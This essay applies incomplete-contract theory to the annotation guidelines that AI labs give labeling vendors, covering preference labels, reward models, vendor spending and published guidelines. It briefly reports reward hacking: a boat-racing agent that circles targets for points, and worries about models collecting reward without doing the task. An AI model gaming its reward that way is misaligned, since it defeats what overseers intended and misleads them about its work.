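# Annotation guidelines as incomplete contracts between AI labs and labeling vendors

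## What labs buy from labeling vendors, and in what sense a guideline is a contract

AI labs buy human judgments from annotators, usually through vendors, which are firms that recruit and manage them. In much of this work, an annotator reads two answers that an AI system has given to the same request and records which one is better. To decide what counts as "better", the annotator consults a guideline, a document in which the lab sets out rules, priorities and examples. No guideline settles every case an annotator will meet. Economists have long studied agreements that do not state what each party must do in every situation that can arise, and call them incomplete contracts.

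How far the comparison holds depends on what the lab gets for its money, and the smallest unit of that is a single label.

### One label, from prompt to model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is four sentences long and accurate, but it leaves out the risk to the kidneys. Answer B is three times as long and covers the kidney risk, but gets the maximum daily dose slightly wrong. The annotator's guideline ranks accuracy above completeness, but it has no rule for whether a missing warning is a failure of accuracy or only of completeness. The annotator picks B and goes on to the next comparison.

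Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how labs collect such a choice. The two answers normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on an unrelated model's answers help less. The annotator rates the pair on a scale, commonly one with five points running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. With either scale, the lab typically trains only on which answer was preferred, not on how strongly.

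This leaves a preference label, which records that the annotator chose B over A for this prompt. As Lambert points out, B only has to be better than A, not correct. A model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

The lab then uses a large number of such labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical tool for ranking things from paired comparisons:

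P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If B scores one point higher, its chance rises to 73 percent, and if it scores two points higher, to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as likely as possible. The lab then trains the original model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

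One label about ibuprofen has no noticeable effect. But if annotators across a project resolve the same doubt in the same way, the reward model will learn to score long answers full of warnings more highly, and the chatbot will write more of them. The training uses the annotators' choices, not the guideline itself. Unless the lab also collects and uses written reasons, the choice of B looks the same in the data whether the annotator weighed the kidney warning against the wrong dose or just liked the longer answer.

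### Who promises what to whom

Four parties help produce a label. The lab commissions it and writes, or at least approves, the guideline. The vendor finds, manages and pays the annotators, and delivers the finished data. The annotator chooses the label. A reviewer, who may work for either company or may be a more experienced annotator, checks some of the labels and corrects them or sends them back. The lab's and vendor's operations can overlap. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI processes its contractors' data through its own internal platform, Feather, so people recruited by a vendor may spend their working day in the lab's software.

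The commercial agreement between a lab and a vendor is separate from the guideline. It covers price, volume, delivery dates and ownership of the data. Vendors' standard terms tend to come in two layers, with general legal terms for every job and a shorter order document for each one. Sama's *Master Service Agreement* leaves the details of the annotation work to "one or more Statements of Work", and Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022) took effect through an order form. Appen's customer terms (2022) list labeling and "making relevance judgments" among the services a statement of work may cover. To deliver relevance judgments, a vendor also needs an account of what is relevant, which the guideline provides.

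Guidelines do have legal force further down the chain, in contracts with annotators. Moonvalley, an AI company, uses its *Annotator Master Services Agreement* to require annotators to follow every guideline it publishes, the requirements shown for each project, and any additional instructions sent through the platform's messaging system. Under Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, the requirements and specifications displayed for a project become part of the statement of work when an annotator accepts the project. In both cases the guideline is legally part of the contract, though Moonvalley can add to it by sending a message and reserves the right to reject work in its "sole discretion".

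Those are agreements with annotators. Lambert gives an unusually frank account of the deals between labs and vendors, and describes a seller's market. Vendors can organize only a limited number of people at once, so they favor big orders and customers with an influential name or the prospect of large future spending. A newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a team's business. Labs have to schedule work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead, and cannot always postpone it. The default terms often forbid the buyer to release the resulting material openly. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly data deliveries. Labs probably spend millions of dollars on data that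 is never used in a final model, which Lambert treats as a normal cost of the business.

The buyer and the vendor agree on the task instructions after they settle the contract, which is the detail in Lambert's account that matters most for contract theory. The instructions are intricate, with corner cases and priorities, and the parties write them when the money and people are already committed. So at signing, neither side has a full description of a good label, and the price cannot reflect how hard the guideline will be to apply. The vendor can promise to follow whatever the two sides later agree, but that is a promise to cooperate, which a court would find hard to measure. Lambert reports the sequence from experience of the trade, but the claim that it weakens the lab's control over quality is an inference from theory. The parties use the early weeks of delivery to narrow down goals and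 method, which presumably restores some of that control.

### How much labs spend, and on what

The available figures are mostly estimates and leaks, but they agree on the scale. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms. The Forbes figure is uncertain because it came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

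The vendors' figures are firmer. Innodata, whose accounts are public, had revenue of $251.7 million in 2025, up 48 percent from the year before, according to its *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results* (2026). Mercor, only three years old, is now much bigger. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath chatbots and agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. A Chinese digest of the same reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which leaves about a third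 for its other costs and profit.

These totals cover much more than preference labels. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered views from 18 people in the business. They found that vendors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now also sell reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or the messaging tool Slack, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the attempts. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a lab that wants exclusive use pays four to five times the ordinary price. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

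Human experts still do much of the writing. Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers who design the tasks, write the expected solutions and draft rubrics, which list separate criteria for scoring an answer. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. At the time, its chief executive, Foody (2026), described the business in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* as evaluations, training data and practice environments, and said its network had more than five million experts. It is unclear how much of the labs' money still goes to plain comparisons of two answers.

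The newer products still rely on incomplete instructions. Rubrics and automatic tests are both written accounts of what "better" means. A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests even though some reflect better engineering decisions, a difference the tests do not detect. The interviewees worried most about a model collecting the reward without doing the task. Somebody has to write down what doing the task consists of, and labs often buy these descriptions from the same firms that sell them labels.

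### The vocabulary of contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, sets out the basic terms for readers who work on AI. It starts with the relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract between the two is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. It would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's aims, but in practice people cannot write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete, does not capture everything the parties mean. They do not expect delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

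By the same standard, a complete guideline would give the right label for every pair of answers to every possible prompt. A lab with such a guideline would hardly need annotators, since it could use the guideline to score the answers directly.

Performance is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if one of them could prove it to an outside enforcer, such as a court, at reasonable cost. The quality of labels is often observable but not verifiable. A researcher at the lab who reads fifty labels on medical questions may see that the annotators were careless, and the vendor's manager may privately agree. But to convince a judge, the lab would have to show that A was the better answer about ibuprofen, under a guideline with no rule for missing warnings. Late delivery and short counts are much easier to prove, so a court can enforce the commercial agreement's terms on deadlines and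 quantities far more easily than its terms on quality. This helps explain Moonvalley's clause on rejecting work, because a customer with the sole right to decide doesn't have to prove anything, though the annotator then bears the risk that the customer decides unfairly.

Some conduct is not even observable. Economists call it moral hazard when a principal has to live with the results of an agent's action but cannot see the action itself. An annotator who reads both answers closely and one who glances at their length may hand in the same label, and the difference shows up, if at all, only across many items. Buyers of training tasks are well aware of the problem. One researcher asked Barber and Denain about the contractors who write the tasks, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs [large language models]?" The problem occurs twice, because the vendor cannot fully see how the annotator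 works and the lab cannot fully see how the vendor manages.

Where courts are of little use, people rely on relational contracts, a term that economists and legal scholars use differently. Economists mean a set of promises that the parties keep because each values future business with the other. For example, a vendor redoes a poor batch at its own expense, though no clause requires it to, because it wants the next order. Legal scholars in the tradition of Stewart Macaulay and Ian Macneil include such pressures, along with guilt and shame, but they also think that shared norms, custom and law add terms to the contract that nobody wrote down.

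Both senses apply to labeling. The prospect of future orders gives a vendor a reason to please the lab, but when the guideline omits a case, the annotator still has to work out what would please the lab. To do that, the annotator has to draw on a general sense of what a good answer about medicine looks like, which is an unwritten term in the lawyers' sense.

A guideline can be called a contract in the economic sense, which covers any arrangement that ties rewards to conduct, whether it is enforced by a court or by a customer's ability to take future business elsewhere. One could argue that a guideline is closer to an employer's orders, since one side can change it by sending a message. This objection has some force against the idea that the two parties bargain over each rule. It matters less to the economic analysis, in which orders are one of the ordinary ways to fill a gap in an incomplete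 contract. That analysis concerns who has the right to give the orders and whether the person who receives them has reason to carry them out faithfully.

### The box carrier and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, not labeling firms. A reward function is the rule that assigns a value to each action an AI system might take in each situation. Designers intend it to be right in every situation, but it is right only in those they thought of. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such failures are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

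Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. People who draft contracts or design rewards fail to foresee every circumstance, and they save effort by leaving out cases they could have covered. A reward function cannot depend on something that no known technique can teach a machine, much as a contract cannot usefully depend on a fact that no court can verify. Some gaps are deliberate, since the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, just as a designer may plan to revise the reward.

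Their central example adapts a case from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward function includes no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot goes straight through it. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around it. The person reads an implied term into the agreement and expects that ignoring it would lead to a pay deduction, a lost job, a bad reputation, or just embarrassment.

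Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture, but do not test, that AI systems will need some equivalent of this ability to consult a community's norms and predict what it would punish. They do not think a fixed list of norms would be enough, because what people care about depends on the situation. For example, nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, unless it is sacred to those patients, who may then care very much.

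### The contract behind the reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the reward function as a contract between the designer and the machine. The labeling contract comes one step earlier. A lab that trains on preference labels fits a reward model to them instead of writing the reward function by hand. Paid workers produce those labels through a vendor, following a guideline. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention learning from human feedback as a technique that grew out of the limits on what designers can specify. But a lab that cannot write down the value of every possible answer must still write instructions for the people who judge the answers, and it cannot make those instructions complete either.

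In one respect, the economics fits this earlier step better than it fits AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had to justify applying a theory of self-interested agents to machines that, in principle, have only the goals their designers give them. Applying it to annotators and vendors needs no such justification, because they have their own financial interests and economists developed the theory of hidden effort and unprovable quality with people and firms in mind.

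The earlier step also involves people, who have the judgment the robot lacked. An annotator can see that a warning about kidneys matters even if the guideline never mentions kidneys, and this judgment is presumably a large part of what a lab pays for when it hires people. But the vase is an easy case, because almost anyone would walk around it and its owner will notice if it breaks. Sensible people disagree about which of two competent answers to a medical question is better, and the lab may want something other than what the annotator's own community would approve. Unless someone rereads that pair of answers, neither the vendor nor the lab will learn that the label was misjudged.

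## Why no guideline can cover every case

A lab could close the gap in the ibuprofen example by adding a sentence that says a missing safety warning counts as a failure of accuracy. It would then have to say which warnings count, whether the rule still holds when the user is a pharmacist, and how a missing warning compares with a wrong dose. Contract theory offers several explanations of why people stop adding terms to a contract long before they have covered every case, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used some of them to explain faulty reward functions. Applying these explanations to guidelines is mostly inference, though published labeling projects provide some evidence.

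### Cases nobody foresaw, or nobody thought worth a clause

Chatbot users can type anything, and the people who write a guideline have seen only a sample of what they type. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a set of models derived from GPT-3, partly from requests that customers had typed into a test interface. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors marked about 8 percent of the prompts used for the reward model as ambiguous. For those prompts, the contractors had to guess what was being asked before they could compare the answers.

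Lack of foresight explains less about why guidelines fall short than one might expect. Maskin and Tirole (1999) proved in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that rational parties who cannot describe future events may still do as well as parties who can. The main condition is that the best contract would treat two events alike whenever they differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's gains or losses. A lab that never imagined a particular question about ibuprofen could still foresee that some answers would endanger users, and could rank danger above style. The theorem assumes that the parties don't renegotiate, which fits poorly when labs and vendors settle the instructions after they sign.

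People also leave out events they know about. *Costly Contracting in a Long-Term Relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2004) discusses natural gas contracts in the United States. Around 1975, the parties to most of these contracts added a clause for renegotiating the price if the government deregulated the industry. Firms in a regulated industry must always have known that deregulation was possible, so Battigalli and Maggi infer that the firms had thought it too unlikely to justify a clause and later came to see it as more likely. A lab writing a medical guideline can likewise foresee questions about doses for pet rabbits and decide not to cover them.

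Clauses also take effort to read. *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* (Rasmusen, 2001) argues that this effort matters as much as the effort of writing them. In the model, one party proposes a clause, and the other may turn it down because it could hide a trap and checking takes effort. Annotators seldom negotiate over a guideline, so the worry about traps mostly doesn't apply to them, but they still have to work to understand each clause. A lab writes a clause once, and every annotator on the project has to read and remember it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA that used more than 6,400 annotators. If each of them spent one minute reading a new clause, their combined reading time would be about 107 hours.

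### Qualities that words or evidence cannot settle

Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because the answer depended too much on guesses about how people would use the output. An abusive paragraph is harmful coming from a chatbot but may be useful to someone training a detector of abusive text. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. These questions are easier for annotators to answer but cover only part of what "harmful" had meant.

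Even a carefully written definition can have two reasonable readings. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether AI systems apply a user's remembered preferences in the right situations. Its annotation guideline counted a preference only if it was appropriate and helpful for the task. If a user liked a distinctive formatting style, some annotators might find that it made a formal message easier to read, while others might find it out of place. A longer definition of appropriateness might not have helped, and the project kept only the items on which all three annotators agreed.

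Other clauses depend on facts that nobody can prove. OpenAI wanted its annotators to infer what the writer of each prompt had intended, but the InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that an annotator's reading might differ from the writer's intention. A lab can still write "prefer the answer the user wanted", but it cannot use that sentence to show a court that a vendor broke its promise. Economists disagree about how much incompleteness such facts explain. Rasmusen notes that when both parties can see a fact that a court cannot, they can sometimes design an arrangement that uses it anyway. Such an arrangement would not help here, because neither the lab nor the vendor can see what an absent user intended.

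### Gaps left on purpose

A lab may postpone a decision because it expects to know more later. During training, OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers knew this conflicted with their other aims when a user asked for something harmful, but handling such requests properly required "difficult design decisions" that they left to future work. Parties to a contract can also leave a gap for someone better informed, such as a court, to fill. In labeling, a reviewer might fill it.

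People also omit events that they can foresee and describe, which postponement doesn't explain. Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024), in *More is Less*, suggest that a clause for one event becomes a reference point for others. The clause leaves less to argue about if that event occurs, but it can make agreement harder if something else happens. Suppose a guideline says that an answer about ibuprofen must mention the kidneys. An annotator who meets a question about paracetamol may conclude from this clause either that a liver warning is just as necessary or that the lab would have mentioned the liver if it cared.

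Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, go further and argue that vagueness is often part of good design. When some parts of a job are unverifiable, it can be best to leave other parts open, even if a court could check them. In Rasmusen's summary, this is because whatever the parties leave out of the contract can serve as a threat against a partner who behaves badly in ways nobody can prove. For example, a lab cannot prove that a vendor's annotators were careless. The number of future orders is easy to verify, but the lab gains by leaving it out of the contract, because it can then order less from a careless vendor instead of being bound to keep buying.

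Rasmusen also describes a second mechanism, from work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that applies more directly to the guideline. An employer who pays a salesman by sales volume, and cannot observe the help he gives colleagues, should expect him to stop helping. A contract that didn't tie pay to sales might work better. In labeling, a strict limit on the length of a good answer is easy to check. If the vendor rewards annotators for applying it, they have reason to spend more time counting words and less time looking up doses. This is a prediction from theory, and it assumes that the lab or vendor ties pay or penalties to the limit.

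Some labs leave a guideline vague because they want to find out what people prefer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about them, told participants to judge by overall preference and did not tell them that a more personal answer was better. When ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer as before in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that some inconsistency arises because the same person's judgments vary, and it isn't clear that any clause in a guideline would prevent that.

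### Rules, standards and silence

When a lab writes a clause to cover a case, it has to choose between a rule and a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what they did. In an annotation guideline, "An answer that misstates the maximum dose always loses" is a rule, and "Prefer the answer a careful pharmacist would give" is a standard.

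Rules usually cost more to create than standards, but standards cost more to use because everyone who applies one has to work out what it requires. This favors rules for situations that come up often, since the lab pays to draft a rule once but pays for an annotator's time to interpret a standard at every use. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule as intended when they can easily find out how it applies to them. How detailed a law should be is a separate question, because a rule can be crude or elaborate. A crude rule catches cases that it shouldn't. Under the rule about doses, for example, an annotator would have to fail an excellent answer for a harmless rounding error.

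In law, a judge eventually decides what a standard such as "reasonable" meant in a particular dispute, and other people can learn from the decision. In labeling, when nobody rereads a pair of answers, the annotator alone decides what a standard such as "a careful pharmacist" means, and the next annotator learns nothing from that decision.

A lab can also write a blanket instruction or say nothing. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, called a contract rigid if its obligations vary too little with circumstances, and said it left discretion if it described the required behavior in too little detail. Their later paper illustrates this with an airport guard whose employer wants passports checked only when the passenger has a moustache. A contingent clause requires the check only for those passengers. A rigid clause has the guard check everyone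 or no one, and an empty clause leaves the decision to the guard. Longer clauses cost more to write. When that cost is large, the model predicts that employers will leave low-value tasks to discretion, cover mid-value ones with rigid rules, and write contingent clauses only for the most valuable.

For a chatbot, that might mean no rule on British or American spelling, a blanket preference for shorter answers, and detailed conditions for medical doses. But in the model, the agent always wants the opposite of what the principal wants. Annotators normally don't care which answer about ibuprofen is rated higher, although they may well want to finish quickly. Where they understand the subject, their discretion probably does a lab less harm than the model implies. Under the model, everyone also reads the contract's words the same way, which is unlikely with a guideline.

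### When a clause pays for itself

All this suggests a simple test. A lab should add a clause when the expected loss from the wrong labels it would prevent is greater than the cost of the clause:

number of labels × share in which the case arises × fall in the error rate × loss per error > cost of the clause

In a hypothetical project of 50,000 labels, a certain case arises in 0.2 percent of them, or 100 labels. Without a clause covering the case, annotators misjudge 40 percent of these labels. If each of the 40 errors costs the lab $20, the total loss is $800. Drafting the clause takes five hours at $80 an hour, or $400, and having 500 annotators each spend a minute reading it at $30 an hour adds $250. The clause is worth its $650 cost if it prevents all the errors, but modest changes in these figures could reverse that result.

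| Invented scenario | Errors prevented | Loss avoided | Cost of clause | Worth writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 40 | $800 | $650 | Yes |
| Case arises in 0.1% of labels | 20 | $400 | $650 | No |
| Clause cuts misjudgments to 10%, not to zero | 30 | $600 | $650 | No |
| Same labels shared among 1,000 annotators | 40 | $800 | $900 | No |
| Project doubles to 100,000 labels, same 500 annotators | 80 | $1,600 | $650 | Yes |

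With the starting figures, the clause is not worthwhile if the case arises in fewer than about 0.16 percent of labels. This is consistent with the gas contracts, where a clause became worthwhile once the event seemed more likely.

Rare cases can add up to many errors even when none of them justifies its own clause. Suppose there are 200 kinds of case, each arising in 0.1 percent of labels, or a fifth of the work in total. If annotators misjudge 40 percent of these labels, 4,000 out of 50,000 will be wrong, costing $80,000. Writing all 200 clauses would cost $130,000, so a sensible lab would accept the errors. A guideline can therefore include every clause worth writing and still leave 8 percent of labels wrong. A single standard covering all the cases might do better. If it cost $5,000 and lowered the rate of misjudgment from 40 to 30 percent, it would prevent 1,000 errors and $20,000 in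 losses.

In practice the lab doesn't know these numbers. A pilot batch of 1,000 labels would contain about two examples of a case that arises 0.2 percent of the time, too few to show how often annotators get it wrong. The loss per error is even harder to estimate, because a mistake that most annotators share damages a reward model more than scattered mistakes do. A single figure of $20 per error is therefore too low for the gaps that matter most.

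### What OpenAI told its annotators

OpenAI published some of its InstructGPT instructions, so readers can see where one lab stopped specifying what annotators should do. The instructions date from 2022 and are now a historical example. About 40 contractors, hired on the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, did the labeling. The longest published extract covers the final evaluations, in which annotators judged whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless.

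The guideline defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and gives examples of each. A helpful answer does not assume that "football" means the American game, and a truthful one does not go along with a question that presupposes Hillary Clinton went to jail. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outweigh helpfulness. The guideline allows an exception only if one output is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. In Battigalli and Maggi's terms, this is a contingent clause, though it relies on vague words like "much" and "slightly". The instruction that OpenAI used during training, to put helpfulness first, was much closer to a rigid clause.

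The instructions help up to a point with the two ibuprofen answers. The subject is medical, so the exception for helpfulness does not apply. Answer A leaves out a risk and answer B gets a dose wrong, so the annotator should ask which is more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie if that isn't clear. Asking about harm is better than asking "which is better?", but the annotator still needs to know some pharmacology, and perhaps how well the user's kidneys work.

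Under the guidelines in the extract, annotators are to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The guidance on trade-offs ends with an instruction to use their "best judgment".

Even instructions about a page long can contain drafting errors. A shorter set, on rating abusive text, introduces a scale from 0 to 2 for how plausibly an output continues a sentence, then defines the same scale with values of 1, 4 and 7, and later treats a score of 2 as a plausible continuation. OpenAI did say it amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent.

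The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, hired from the same sources but without the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. OpenAI called these rates quite high, and researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed only about 73 percent of the time. Two trained annotators still disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. The figures don't show how much of this disagreement came from gaps in the instructions rather than carelessness, differences in taste or pairs of similar quality.

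### A guideline from 2025, and the option of throwing cases away

NVIDIA's project is a useful comparison because Wang and colleagues also published their guideline. Annotators first flagged tasks they should not rate, such as those containing real people's personal data. They then scored each answer on five separate scales, ranked the pair and explained the ranking in a sentence or two. Particular kinds of work had extra instructions, such as checking whether code had enough comments and followed established style. But the instructions for flagging personal data, after a long list of examples and exceptions, still rely on annotators to "exercise discretion".

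The two rating scales also differ in how they handle undecided cases. OpenAI's annotators could declare a tie, while NVIDIA's had to say that one answer was at least slightly better, unless neither was valid. NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three judgments closest to each other. It dropped the pair if even those were far apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important.

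Agreement in the remaining data was very high, at 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 72.6 percent, because it is a different statistic and NVIDIA calculated it after removing outlying judgments and disputed pairs. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering for the result, and do not mention the guideline.

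*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another reward model project, combined both approaches. Its annotators had separate guidelines for different tasks, more and less objective questions, and different levels of controversy. They also discarded pairs when they could not tell which answer was better.

Discarding a disputed case takes less work than writing a clause for it, and this is sensible for a test like *BenchPreS*, where a disputed item would make a model's mistakes hard to interpret. In training data, however, discarding these cases leaves a gap that agreement statistics don't show. The reward model will still have to score answers of the disputed kind, and it will extrapolate from easier pairs because no annotator or reviewer has decided how to judge them.

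### Whether longer instructions work

The clause test assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes once a clause exists. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from operation videos. Of these annotators, 156 were employees of four professional labeling companies and 708 worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each person received one of three sets of instructions: a minimal 168-word text, an extended 446-word text with counterexamples and uncommon cases, or a 961-word version that added pictures and rare cases. Together they annotated 14,040 images.

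The extended text made no significant difference, but the version with pictures did. Compared with the extended text, it reduced severe errors, such as missing an instrument completely, at all five providers, by a median of 34 percent. Compared with the minimal text, it cut the odds of a severe error by 63 percent. Most of the gain came on difficult images, such as those with poor light or overlapping instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, pictures did not significantly improve their outlines.

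Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. The annotators expected both fuller text and pictures to help, but in the experiment only the pictures did. The type of annotator mattered even more than the instructions. Professionals' odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of Mechanical Turk workers.

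The best version had twice as many words as the extended text and covered more rare cases, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pictures. The experiment used a single set of images because the companies might have recognized a repeated design. The labeling company understand.ai provided the annotations and part of the funding, and had employed the lead author.

Rädsch and colleagues believe that their findings apply to other fields. Their finding about text seems more likely to carry over to preference labels than their finding about example images, since annotators can skim extra paragraphs about chatbots at least as easily. An instrument in a dark corner of a photograph is either there or not, and an example image shows annotators what to look for. An example pair of chatbot answers shows which one the lab preferred, but annotators have to work out why and then decide whether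 the same reason applies to the next pair. A written explanation beside each example might help, but the image experiment did not test this.

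## How annotators decide what the guideline leaves open

When a guideline doesn't cover a pair of answers, the annotator still has to choose between them. Usually the only record of that choice is the label, so researchers have to study large numbers of labels to infer how annotators use their discretion. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues developed a method for this in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

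### Principles that agree, conflict or don't apply

The method starts from a list of principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", and checks which of the two answers each principle favors, if either. The pair is a case of consensus if at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other, conflict if principles favor different answers, and indifference if no principle favors either.

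When accuracy and completeness are both on the list, the ibuprofen pair is a conflict, because accuracy favors answer A, which gets the dose right, and completeness favors answer B, which includes the kidney warning. If B had also given the right dose, there would be a consensus for B. Two answers that differ only in their greeting would probably be a case of indifference, where the annotator can choose either one but no principle on the list explains the choice.

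A consensus leaves no room for discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against it arbitrary:

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus ÷ all choices in consensus cases

For conflicts, they measure how often one principle wins against another, which they call supremacy:

supremacy of accuracy over completeness = conflicts in which the annotator sides with accuracy ÷ all conflicts between the two

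Both measures leave out pairs on which the annotator has no preference. The researchers then use each principle's wins and losses to calculate a priority score, much like a chess rating, with a formula of the same form as Bradley-Terry. To compare two annotators, they calculate the share of principle pairs that the two rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0 percent, reversed rankings 100 percent, and random ones about 50 percent on average.

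They tested this on the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how a chatbot should behave. They had OpenAI's model GPT-4o judge which answer better fit each statement.

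Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. The table's first two columns of figures show arbitrariness, and the last two show how far each ranking of principles differs from the human annotators' ranking.

| Who or what chose | Arbitrary, hh-rlhf | Arbitrary, PKU | Ranking differs, hh-rlhf | Ranking differs, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
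| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with its reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with its reward model | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | under 1% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
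| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

In hh-rlhf, the human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

The reward models learned the human ranking fairly well. They also went against the consensus slightly less often than the humans did, perhaps because training averaged out some stray choices. The language models trained with those reward models did not come closer to the human ranking. Before this training, Llama-3's ranking differed from the human one by 69.0 percent and Mistral's by 39.1 percent. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. But they tested the language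 models by asking which of two answers was better, whereas training had rewarded them for writing good answers, so a model could have learned to write what annotators like without learning to judge answers as they do.

### How much to trust GPT-4o's consensus

The 28.9 percent figure measures how often the annotators' choices departed from 21 principles that somebody else applied afterwards. Anthropic had largely left the annotators to their own intuitions, and they never saw the principles, so the figure cannot show that an annotator or vendor broke an instruction.

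The standard depends on GPT-4o, so that model's own score of under 1 percent mostly shows that it agrees with itself, as the researchers point out. They checked whether GPT-4o favored whichever answer came first and dropped the few pairs where it did. This check would not reveal a mistaken idea of what counts as cruel or helpful, and they acknowledge that applying even a single principle can take discretion.

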